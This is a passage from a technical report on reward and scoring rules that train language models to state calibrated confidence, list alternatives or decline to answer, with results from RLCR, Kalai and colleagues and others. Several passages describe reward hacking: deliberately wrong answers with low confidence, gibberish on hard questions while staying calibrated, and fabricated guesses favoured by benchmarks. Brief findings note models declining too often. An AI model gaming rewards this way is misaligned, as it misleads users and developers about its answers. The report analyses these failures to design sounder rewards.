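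The clipping in *Rewarding Doubt* would solve this problem. If q cannot go below 0.001, the difference never exceeds 6.9, so a bonus of 7 would satisfy the condition (this report's calculation). In practice, the failure happens less consistently than the theory suggests. With the logarithm and a bonus of 1, Damani and colleagues' model ended up giving non-answers on a deliberately uncertain toy task, but on HotpotQA it reached 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, only slightly worse than with the squared error. Tan and colleagues extend the conditions to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence.

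*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) uses a cruder reward, where the size of the bonus matters too. It sorts confidence into "certain" and "uncertain". The model gets 1 point for a right answer, plus β points if it is certain and right or uncertain and wrong, and loses β points otherwise. An uncertain answer therefore earns β + p(1 − 2β) on average, so if β is above one half, an answer sure to be wrong scores higher than an honest guess (worked out here). The paper calls this nonsense strategy the "calibrated but wrong" shortcut. Even with a small β, the confidence part of the reward only elicits whether p is above 50%.

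### What training with RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with its answer, and then states its confidence. Each question came with eight paragraphs. Both paragraphs needed for the answer were present for a third of the questions, one was missing for another third, and both were missing for the rest, so uncertainty was often warranted. The table compares the result with that of the 1-or-0 reward, alone and with a second model of the same size trained afterwards to estimate whether each answer is right.

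| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 1 or 0 | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| 1 or 0, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the kind of question it was trained on, the model lost almost no accuracy and became nearly perfectly calibrated. On mathematics problems, its calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with similar accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds of question, training with RLCR produced half the calibration error of training with the ordinary reward, but the remaining error of 0.21 was still too large for a user to rely on a stated 40%.

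Averages over several sets of questions can also make a poorly calibrated model look better than it is. The model trained on the 1-or-0 reward stated probabilities of 85% to 100% on every set. It therefore looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where about 90% of its answers were right.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

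They also tried training the answers and the confidence separately, as *Rewarding Doubt* does. Starting from a model already trained with the 1-or-0 reward, they used the Brier score to train only the analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the earlier training left a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. When they trained the answers with the Brier score alone as well, accuracy fell to zero.

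The confidences a model states in separate replies can be inconsistent. If only one answer can be right, its confidences in different answers should add up to at most 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to each question and added up the confidences of the distinct answers. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other datasets, where the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers. A user who sees only one reply cannot notice this, which is one argument for having the model list its alternatives in a single reply.

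### A quadratic score with zeros for everything unnamed

RLCR's sum of two rewards is equivalent to a single classic rule, the quadratic score 2rᵢ − (r₁² + … + rₘ²), where r₁, …, rₘ are the probabilities reported for the m possible answers and rᵢ is the one for the correct answer. Suppose the model reports q for the answer it names and 0 for every other answer. The score is then 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² if the named answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, exactly as in RLCR. Chandak and colleagues derive the reward this way, from the multiclass form of the score with a constant dropped.

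They add that the zeros are not strictly honest, since a forecaster who names A may well give other answers some probability. Ideally it would report every guess, an option they leave to future work. The algebra for this is short (worked out here). Suppose the model names several different answers and reports qᵢ for answer i, whose real probability is pᵢ. The average quadratic score is the sum over the named answers of

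2pᵢqᵢ − qᵢ² = pᵢ² − (qᵢ − pᵢ)².

Each named answer contributes its own RLCR reward, whatever else is on the list. The model does best by stating each answer's true probability pᵢ, which adds pᵢ² on average. "A, 40%; B, 20%" therefore earns an average of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. Naming the 400 minor places as well, at 0.1% each, would add only 0.0004 in total, so the model doesn't need to list them or estimate how many there are. The reader can still find the remainder by subtraction, because honest probabilities of 40% and 20% leave 40% for the unnamed places.

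This works because the formula doesn't depend on the probabilities adding up to 1. It therefore also works when several answers are right, and each right answer on the list then adds 2qᵢ to the score. The grader must notice when one answer appears twice in different words, since each copy would otherwise earn its own reward.

A developer who finds the lists too long can subtract a fixed penalty from the score for each entry. With a penalty of 0.01, an answer is worth naming only if p² exceeds 0.01, which means a probability above 10%. The penalty doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still maximizes its expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. On the engraver question, the model would name only A and B.

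### The other two rules on a partial list

The logarithmic and spherical scores lack this property (worked out here). Under the logarithmic score, an unlisted answer has a reported probability of 0, so the model scores minus infinity whenever the right answer is not on its list. The response "A, 40%; B, 20%" has a 40% chance of omitting the right answer, so its average score is minus infinity, and changing the two probabilities cannot fix this. The average can be finite only if the list contains every answer that has any chance of being right.

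The spherical score fails less visibly. It divides the probability given to the true answer by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the listed probabilities, so doubling every number on the list changes nothing. A lone answer given any probability q above zero earns q/√(q²) = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is the same as the 1-or-0 reward. With two answers, the score elicits only the ratio of their probabilities, so "A, 40%; B, 20%" earns as much as "A, 67%; B, 33%", although the second leaves no probability for a third answer. This doesn't matter when the list is complete, because the probabilities must then add up to 1, which fixes their scale.

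### Adding "something else" as an outcome

The obvious fix is to treat the remainder as a separate outcome, so that the model reports "A, 40%; B, 20%; something else, 40%". The probabilities then cover every case and add up to 100%. The logarithmic score stays finite, and the spherical score elicits the actual probabilities instead of their ratios. For any given list, all three rules are strictly proper again.

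However, the model chooses which answers to list, and the shortest list now scores highest. The table gives the average scores of honest reports (calculated here).

| Answers named | Quadratic, unnamed answers at zero | Quadratic, with "something else" | Spherical, with "something else" | Logarithmic, with "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.72 | −0.67 |
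| A and B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −1.05 |
| All 402 places | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −3.45 |

If the model names no answers, "Something else, 100%" is always true and earns the top score under all three rules. Moving an answer with probability p out of a remainder r changes the average quadratic score by −2p(r − p), so naming it never helps, and "something else" becomes another form of the nonsense answer. With one named answer, the quadratic score including "something else" is 1 − 2(q − c)², which is the binary Brier score on a different scale. The defective reward at the start of this section and RLCR therefore both apply the quadratic rule, and differ only in whether the remainder counts as an outcome.

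A scoring rule that keeps the remainder can still reward naming answers by subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the true answer is unlisted. With the logarithmic score and a penalty of 5, naming A raises the average score by 1.33 and then naming B raises it by another 0.62, but adding a minor place lowers it by 0.002. The best report is therefore "A, 40%; B, 20%; something else, 40%". Unlike the quadratic score with zeros, this method requires choosing a penalty, which determines how unlikely an answer can be and still be worth naming.

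Scoring the remainder does less harm in an evaluation than in training. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, records only the option an agent selects and its confidence. Its logarithmic score for multiple-choice questions uses the confidence if the option is right and 1 minus the confidence if it is wrong, which treats all the other options as a single outcome. An agent trained on this score could do well by picking a clearly wrong option and reporting low confidence in it. The test also measures accuracy, which would reveal this strategy.

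### Training models to give several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one reply, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. This is close to the quadratic score on a list, but averaging over three answers gives the errors a third of the weight. An answer with an honestly stated probability p adds p − p(1 − p)/3 on average, which is 0.32 for A, compared with 0.16 under the quadratic score (calculated for this report). The same answers and confidences are best under both scores, but a model loses less under this reward by misstating its confidence.

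They used three quite different tasks:

- **DDXPlus** gives a patient's basic details, symptoms and history, and several diagnoses can count as right.
- **HotpotQA** has one right answer per question, but they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it.
- **MBPP** consists of small programming tasks that can be solved in more than one way.

The comparison is with a model trained by RLCR to give a single answer, which they sampled three times.

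| Task | Training | Right answers per set of three | First answer right | Calibration error of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

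The lists contained more right answers than separate replies on all three tasks, because a model trained to give one answer tends to repeat it. They also used fewer tokens. On DDXPlus, three diagnoses took 510 tokens in one reply and 1,378 in three separate replies. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses at once worked less well than training a model to list them, and gave only 0.49 right diagnoses per set.

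On diagnosis, however, the first answer was right 12 percentage points less often. The reward doesn't make this drop necessary, since the best list of three includes the best single answer. But the reward is the same whether the right diagnosis is listed first or third, and the model reasons far less about each candidate. Either could explain the drop. A patient who acts only on the first diagnosis would be better served by a model trained the older way.

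Puri and colleagues compared the stated chance that a list contains a right answer with how often lists did contain one. Rewarding calibration reduced the gap between the two most where several answers could be right. On DDXPlus, a model trained to list answers had an error of 0.13 without the calibration reward and 0.02 with it. On MBPP, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

On HotpotQA it barely moved, from 0.47 to 0.44. The lists contained the right answer less than 30% of the time, so calibrated confidences would usually have added up to far less than 1, but the model kept making them add up to 1. On the engraver question, it might answer "A, 67%; B, 33%". The reward penalizes this habit, but Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough during training to unlearn it. The reduced weight on the squared errors may have contributed.

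### Giving the remainder a place in the reply

Making the probabilities add up to 1 does no harm if the reply includes an entry for the answers it doesn't name. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask the model to reason about all the possible answers and give each a probability, with a "None of the above" entry for the unlikely ones. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a list that breaks this rule earns −1 in training. Otherwise the model earns the RLCR reward for the answer with the highest probability.

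The reply includes the remainder, but the remainder is not scored as a separate outcome, which avoids the incentive to name no answers. However, the reward does not depend on the individual probabilities given to lower-ranked answers, which are constrained only through the total. A model could assign B's 20% to some other town without lowering its reward.

Asking a model for several answers with probabilities lowered its calibration error even without training. The tests used two sets of open questions, one from HotpotQA without its supporting paragraphs and one of clinical cases. GPT-4.1 had a calibration error of 0.277 when it stated one answer and one confidence, 0.186 when it gave two guesses with probabilities, and 0.100 when it wrote out a distribution. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the errors were 0.630, 0.570 and 0.331 before training and 0.254, 0.153 and 0.093 after it. The trained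 model's accuracy was between 33% and 34% in all three cases.

The trained model's AUROC was almost the same with a single confidence (0.742) as with a distribution (0.748). The distribution made the stated probabilities more realistic overall, but they did not separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

The "None of the above" entry matters most for weaker models. Removing it raised Qwen3-4B's error before training from 0.331 to 0.501, but GPT-4.1's only from 0.100 to 0.126. Wang and colleagues explain that a model gives unreasonable probabilities when it cannot list all the alternatives but must still make the probabilities add up to 1. When less confident, the models generally listed more candidates and gave "None of the above" a larger share, as they should. Before training, this pattern was erratic, and the share dropped sharply for answers given a probability of 30% to 40%.

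Writing out a distribution is less natural when a model works towards one result. On olympiad problems in mathematics and science, Qwen3-4B without training answered 73.4% correctly when it gave a single answer with a confidence, but 67.0% when it had to give a distribution. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of plausible alternatives in step-by-step calculation. After training, the accuracies were 73.7% and 74.0%, and the distribution had a slightly lower calibration error (0.205 against 0.229). Writing out the distribution still took more tokens.

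## Announcing the penalty for a wrong answer and allowing "I don't know"

A model can be honest about its doubt without stating a probability by declining to answer when it is too unsure, and a grader can score that choice. In exams with negative marking, a wrong answer loses points, a blank does not, and candidates know the penalty before they start. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models in their 2025 preprint, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pre-training leaves a model with errors, and that the usual tests then discourage developers from removing them.

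### Why a pre-trained model makes errors

Their analysis compares writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements that a model might plausibly write, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. Any language model can serve as a judge, which accepts a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the judge's test consists of valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half of errors picked uniformly at random. If the judge is wrong on a share m of this test, then

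model's error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. An error that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. If the judge instead rejects some valid statements, a calibrated model must still give all rejected statements the same total probability as the training distribution does. No rejected statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so the valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, and the rest must come from errors.

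The birthday of someone who never appears in the training data has one valid answer and 364 errors. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong on half of the test. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

This result generalizes Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound to models that receive questions and can say "I don't know". It also covers mistakes about things a model could have learned. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model being poorly suited to the task, since it reads tokens instead of letters. They note that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts reliably.

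### Why later training does not remove them

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, so later training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise fabricate. Most tests discourage this, because under the 1-or-0 reward a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Web search doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search fails to settle the question. Kalai and colleagues point out that better models won't eliminate the problem either, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

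Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench, which asks models to repair software, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications. Kalai and colleagues conclude that another specialised hallucination test would achieve little while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Their survey shows that this incentive exists, but not how much of the fabrication in current models it explains.

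### A threshold in the instructions

Their remedy is to add a sentence to each question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points. For a threshold of 0.75, the preprint lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The table applies the rule to the engraver question.

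| Reply | t = 0 | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| "B" | 0.20 | −0.07 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| One of the 400 minor places | 0.001 | −0.33 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model should name town A at a threshold of 0.25 and decline at 0.5. Under the 1-or-0 reward in the first column, stating a minor place as fact scores slightly higher than declining. With the penalty, it loses a third of a point or more.

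Many earlier tests penalized errors without telling the model by how much. A model that guesses more often then does better if the penalty is small and worse if it is large, so no model is best in general unless it is always right. If the instructions state the confidence threshold t, the best policy for any t is to answer when more than t confident and otherwise decline. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can check for it by comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

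Models do not follow such instructions well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models declined more often as the stated penalty or threshold rose, but did not follow the best policy. GPT-4o, for instance, declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. In another of these studies, telling a model that it could abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a decision rule to the choices of the open model Gemma 27B. One extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious.

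### Averaging over many thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried training on stated thresholds. They drew t at random for each mathematics problem, told the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct the scoring rule, and rewarded it by that rule. The trained model declined about equally often whatever the threshold. It declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and often scored below a model trained with the ordinary reward. They attribute this to a noisy training signal. The size of the penalties may also contribute, since a mistake at t = 0.99 loses 99 points and the average penalty over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is infinite. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a similar result from another team, in which a single model responded weakly to the stated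 penalty and separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better.

Wu and colleagues therefore used a program, rather than the model, to determine when to abstain. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the program shows the answer if q is at least the threshold t and "I don't know" otherwise. One reply can then be scored at every threshold, and the reward is the average of those scores.

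Before averaging, they rescale the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and declining 2t − 1. This multiplies the original points by 2(1 − t) and then adds 2t − 1. The added part averages to zero over evenly spread thresholds and does not depend on the reply, so what remains is an average of the original rule with weight 2(1 − t) on threshold t. The program shows the answer at every threshold from 0 to q, which gives

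right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q²

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −q².

Averaging the penalty for wrong answers over thresholds gives exactly the correctness-plus-Brier reward of RLCR, which adds a bonus for right answers to a scoring rule.

The thresholds also show why the formula rewards honesty. An answer with probability p of being right earns (p − t)/(1 − t) on average at threshold t, or 2(p − t) after weighting. Thresholds below p add gains and those above p add losses, so a model that states q = p collects all the gains and none of the losses. For "A, 40%", the gains add up to 0.16. If the model claims 90% instead, the thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 subtract 0.25, leaving −0.09.

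The same reasoning works for any positive weights, so there is a family of such rewards. The table shows three, scaled so that a right answer at the highest confidence earns 1.

| Weight on threshold t | Right answer | Wrong answer | "A, 40%" | "A, 90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − t) | 2q − q² | −q² | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 1 | q | q + ln(1 − q) | 0.09 | −0.48 |
| 1/(6.9t), for t from 0.001 to 0.999 | 1 + (ln q)/6.9 | (ln(1 − q))/6.9 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

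Wu and colleagues obtain the last row by emphasising thresholds near 0 and 1. The row is the sum of the logarithmic score and a bonus of 6.9, divided by 6.9. This is the bonus required when stated confidences cannot go below 0.001. A developer who starts from thresholds gets the right bonus automatically.

The middle row comes from *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), which weights the original, unscaled rule equally across thresholds. Large penalties at high thresholds then count in full, so overconfidence lowers the expected score more than underconfidence does. If the true probability is 40%, stating 70% instead lowers the expected score by 0.12, while stating 10% lowers it by 0.06. Under the correctness-plus-Brier reward, both lower it by 0.09.

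They used the score to evaluate twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models only had to state a confidence with each answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all twelve scored below zero, with calibration errors between 0.49 and 0.84. A model that declined every question would have scored zero. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o was right more often than a small Mistral model but scored much lower, at −5.06, because it was so confident in its wrong answers.

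### Which rewards elicit both honesty and effort

Tan and colleagues ask which rewards of this general kind are safe. Let a right answer stated with confidence q earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q), both smooth functions. They want the honest confidence to earn the highest expected reward, and they want a model that reports honestly never to lose by being more likely to be right. They prove that a pair has both properties if and only if it meets these conditions:

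- f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are the same function, h(q).
- h(q) is never positive.
- As q approaches 0, f(q) is at least as large as g(q).

If h is negative everywhere, the honest report is the only best one, and a higher probability of being right always earns more.

The first two conditions make honesty the best strategy. When the first holds, the expected reward p·f(q) + (1 − p)·g(q) changes with q at the rate (q − p)h(q). Since h is negative, the reward rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards. The third condition rewards effort to answer correctly. An honest model's expected reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this difference is smallest near zero, so it only needs to be checked there.

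The Brier score alone has h = −2 and meets the first two conditions but not the third. Adding RLCR's bonus of 1 for correctness is just enough to meet the third.

A model can exploit a reward that fails the third condition while staying perfectly calibrated. Suppose it is right half the time on some kind of question. Under the Brier score alone, it scores −0.25 if it answers as well as it can and states 50% confidence. If it writes gibberish on half of these questions and states 25% on all of them, it is still perfectly calibrated but scores −0.19 on average. Tan and colleagues warn that a model may do this only on harder questions, where developers could easily miss it.

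They also prove that every reward that meets the conditions is an average over thresholds, plus one constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones. The weight on threshold t is −(1 − t)h(t). For the correctness-plus-Brier reward, h is −2, so the weight is 2(1 − t), as before. The 1-or-0 reward is the extreme case in which every threshold has zero weight and only the constant for right answers is left. Tan and colleagues credit Shuford, Albert and Massengill with nearly the same integrals in 1966, but without the requirement that effort should be rewarded.

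All these rewards encourage the model to state its best guess, however unlikely it is. Some developers may prefer the model to decline when its best guess is only 2% likely. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting the constants f(s) and g(s) from the rewards for right and wrong answers, where s is a chosen confidence. They describe s as the threshold below which declining is better, but for the correctness-plus-Brier reward the threshold is 2s. An honest answer then earns (p − s)² on average, while a refusal graded as a wrong answer at zero confidence earns s², so answering is better only if p exceeds 2s. With s = 0.25, the model would decline to name A, although A is 40% likely. A simpler way to set the threshold at 25% is to leave the reward unchanged, so that an honest answer earns p² on average, and give 0.0625 for "I don't know".

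### What the training achieved

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems with whole-number answers. They also tried a method that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward of each reply, and the critic's prediction at the end of the reply can serve as the confidence.

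The last column below is the average confidence in right answers divided by the average confidence in wrong ones. If the thresholds are evenly spread, declining to answer multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by this same number. The paper reports the number's logarithm.

| Model | Accuracy if it never declines | Calibration error | AUROC | Confidence when right ÷ when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
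| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.1 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Logarithmic version | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 1.2 |

Training with the averaged rewards did not reduce accuracy, and it made the stated confidence far more informative. The small model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5's did, although the small model solved far fewer problems. This comparison favours the small model, because Wu, Liu and colleagues trained it for this purpose on similar problems and only prompted GPT-5. With only 100 problems, the small differences between the trained versions could easily be due to chance.

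A model is behaviourally calibrated if, at each threshold t, at least a share t of the answers it shows are right and less than a share t of the answers it withholds are right. In a direct test, the model trained with the correctness-plus-Brier reward and the critic nearly met both conditions. At strict thresholds, too many of the answers the large commercial models gave were wrong, and at lenient thresholds they withheld too many right answers.

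The skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the model trained on mathematics was right 5.8% of the time. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu, Liu and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar calibration error of 0.45, and see this as evidence that calibration is a transferable skill. But to have an error of 0.46 at 5.8% accuracy, the model must have claimed about 50% confidence on average. The critic, which was best on mathematics, had an error of 0.67.

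### Will benchmark makers change their scoring?

Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. Benchmark makers have some reason to resist, since new scores would not be comparable with old ones. A smaller step would be to publish how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined, so that readers can apply their own penalty. This would only approximate a test with a stated threshold, because a model might decline more or less often when told the penalty.

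Some newer tests do report errors separately. For AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the website Live in the Future lists an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. These add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate cannot be a share of all questions. If it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, GPT-5.5 answered 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%. It would then score 0.20 per question at a threshold of 0.5 and −0.54 at 0.75, well below a model that never answered. The site gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

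An error rate on its own has the opposite fault to accuracy, because a model can bring it to zero by declining every question. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a rate of 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Without the number of useful answers, readers can't tell whether the newer model answers more questions correctly or only declines more often. The threshold rule avoids both faults by counting right and wrong answers in one score.

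### Who should choose the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An archivist who can look up the engraver in town A's parish registers loses an hour if the answer is wrong, and would want to hear "A" even at 20% confidence. An editor about to print a biographical dictionary might want no answer below 95%. Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty should ideally reflect the harm of an error, but consider this impractical for a benchmark because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They propose that the threshold can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, as long as the instructions include it.

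Averaging over thresholds still requires choosing how to weight them, and the weights determine how harshly the reward treats overconfidence. This choice matters less than the choice of a single threshold, though, because an honest report is best whatever the weights. If the model reports 40%, the archivist and the editor can each apply their own threshold to the same reply. In the studies that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reviews, models also made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected score in separate steps rather than all at once. This favours leaving the final decision to a program or a person.

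Whatever the threshold, a bare "I don't know" leaves out partial knowledge, so the archivist never learns that town A is the place to start. Kalai and colleagues concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" do not cover every useful reply, but argue that three categories are better than two. They also have doubts about stated probabilities, since few people would want to read "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". If the model knows a birthday only roughly, "sometime in autumn" would be a more natural answer, but under the threshold rule a grader has to count it as right, wrong or a refusal.

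## Scoring sets and less specific answers

A model can express doubt by giving a less specific answer, such as "A or B" instead of one town or "some time in the 1920s" instead of one year, without stating a probability or refusing to answer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that people often hedge this way. They argue that "likely" has no agreed meaning, and that "an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is without matching how often it is right. A less precise claim is clear, and another program can use it without special treatment.

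Models seldom hedge their guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% vs. 40.2%), but hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

Language models also tend to give more detail than they can get right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born and got three different days in 1958. All three were wrong (the correct date is December 1, 1958), but "1958" would have been right. A reward given only for the full date does not encourage the model to answer with just the year.

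### A price for every answer named

The simplest score for a set of answers is 1 if the truth is in the set and 0 if not, minus a price c for each answer named. If the answers exclude one another, the chance that the set contains the truth is the sum of their probabilities, so the expected score of a set S is

Σ (pᵢ − c), summed over the answers i in S.

Each answer adds pᵢ − c to the expected score whatever else is in the set, so it belongs in the set exactly when its probability pᵢ exceeds c. The table applies this rule to the engraver example, where an empty set means "I don't know".

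| Price per answer | Best reply | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | All 402 places | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | "A or B" | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | "A" | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | "I don't know" | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per answer, naming one of the minor places loses 0.099 on average, so fabrication scores worse than declining. The model never has to state a probability, and the reader learns only which answers have a probability above the penalty. For example, the reader can't tell from "A or B" that A is twice as likely as B.

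For a single answer, this is the threshold rule on a different scale, with the penalty for each listed answer as the confidence threshold. A penalty low enough to allow "A or B" therefore also makes it worthwhile to state a lone answer as fact when it is only 15% likely. Even "A or B" is wrong 40% of the time here, and a reader who sees no probability may well take it as settled.

A fixed penalty for answering at all would help. If this penalty is 0.5, added to the penalties for the set's members, the model gains from answering only when the set's total probability exceeds 0.5 plus those member penalties. Every set worth giving is then right more than half the time. On the engraver question, "A or B" would score 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model would decline to answer.

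Set scores are also closely related to the quadratic score for lists with stated probabilities. If a program includes each answer whenever the penalty per answer is below that answer's stated probability, averaging the set score over penalties from 0 to 1 gives half the quadratic score, much as averaging over thresholds did for a single answer. A set without probabilities is therefore the same report at one penalty. It gives the reader fewer numbers to read, but not the information needed to apply a different penalty.

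### What scores for sets and intervals can elicit

A developer might prefer to specify how often the set should be right, and ask for the smallest set that is at least 90% likely to contain the truth. A score can reward this only if that set is elicitable. A property of a forecaster's beliefs is elicitable if some score makes reporting it correctly better than any incorrect report.

Dates and other quantities have the most developed theory. Gneiting and Raftery discuss scores for the central interval, which leaves equal probability beyond each end. The usual one, published by Robert Winkler in 1972, subtracts the interval's length and a penalty for missing. For an 80% interval, it is

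−(length) − 10 × (distance from the truth to the interval).

An answer of "1920 to 1929" scores −9 if the engraver was born in those years and −39 if the true year was 1932. Extending the interval by a year at one end loses 1 point but avoids a 10-point penalty if the true year lies beyond that end. This raises the expected score as long as the chance that the true year lies beyond that end exceeds 10%, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance on each side.

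*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that this is essentially the only score of its type that treats both ends of the interval alike and stays the same when all the dates shift equally. When the answers are whole numbers, several intervals can have the same expected score. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The intervals 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 then tie at the 80% level, though they contain the truth 80%, 90%, 90% and 100% of the time. With ties like this, a model rewarded for giving years or counts would earn no more on average by choosing the narrowest interval.

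Central intervals can also leave out the most likely values. If the earliest possible year is the most probable and each later year is less probable, the central 80% interval omits the earliest years. The shortest interval with 80% probability starts with those years, but Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score can elicit the shortest interval across a reasonably wide range of beliefs.

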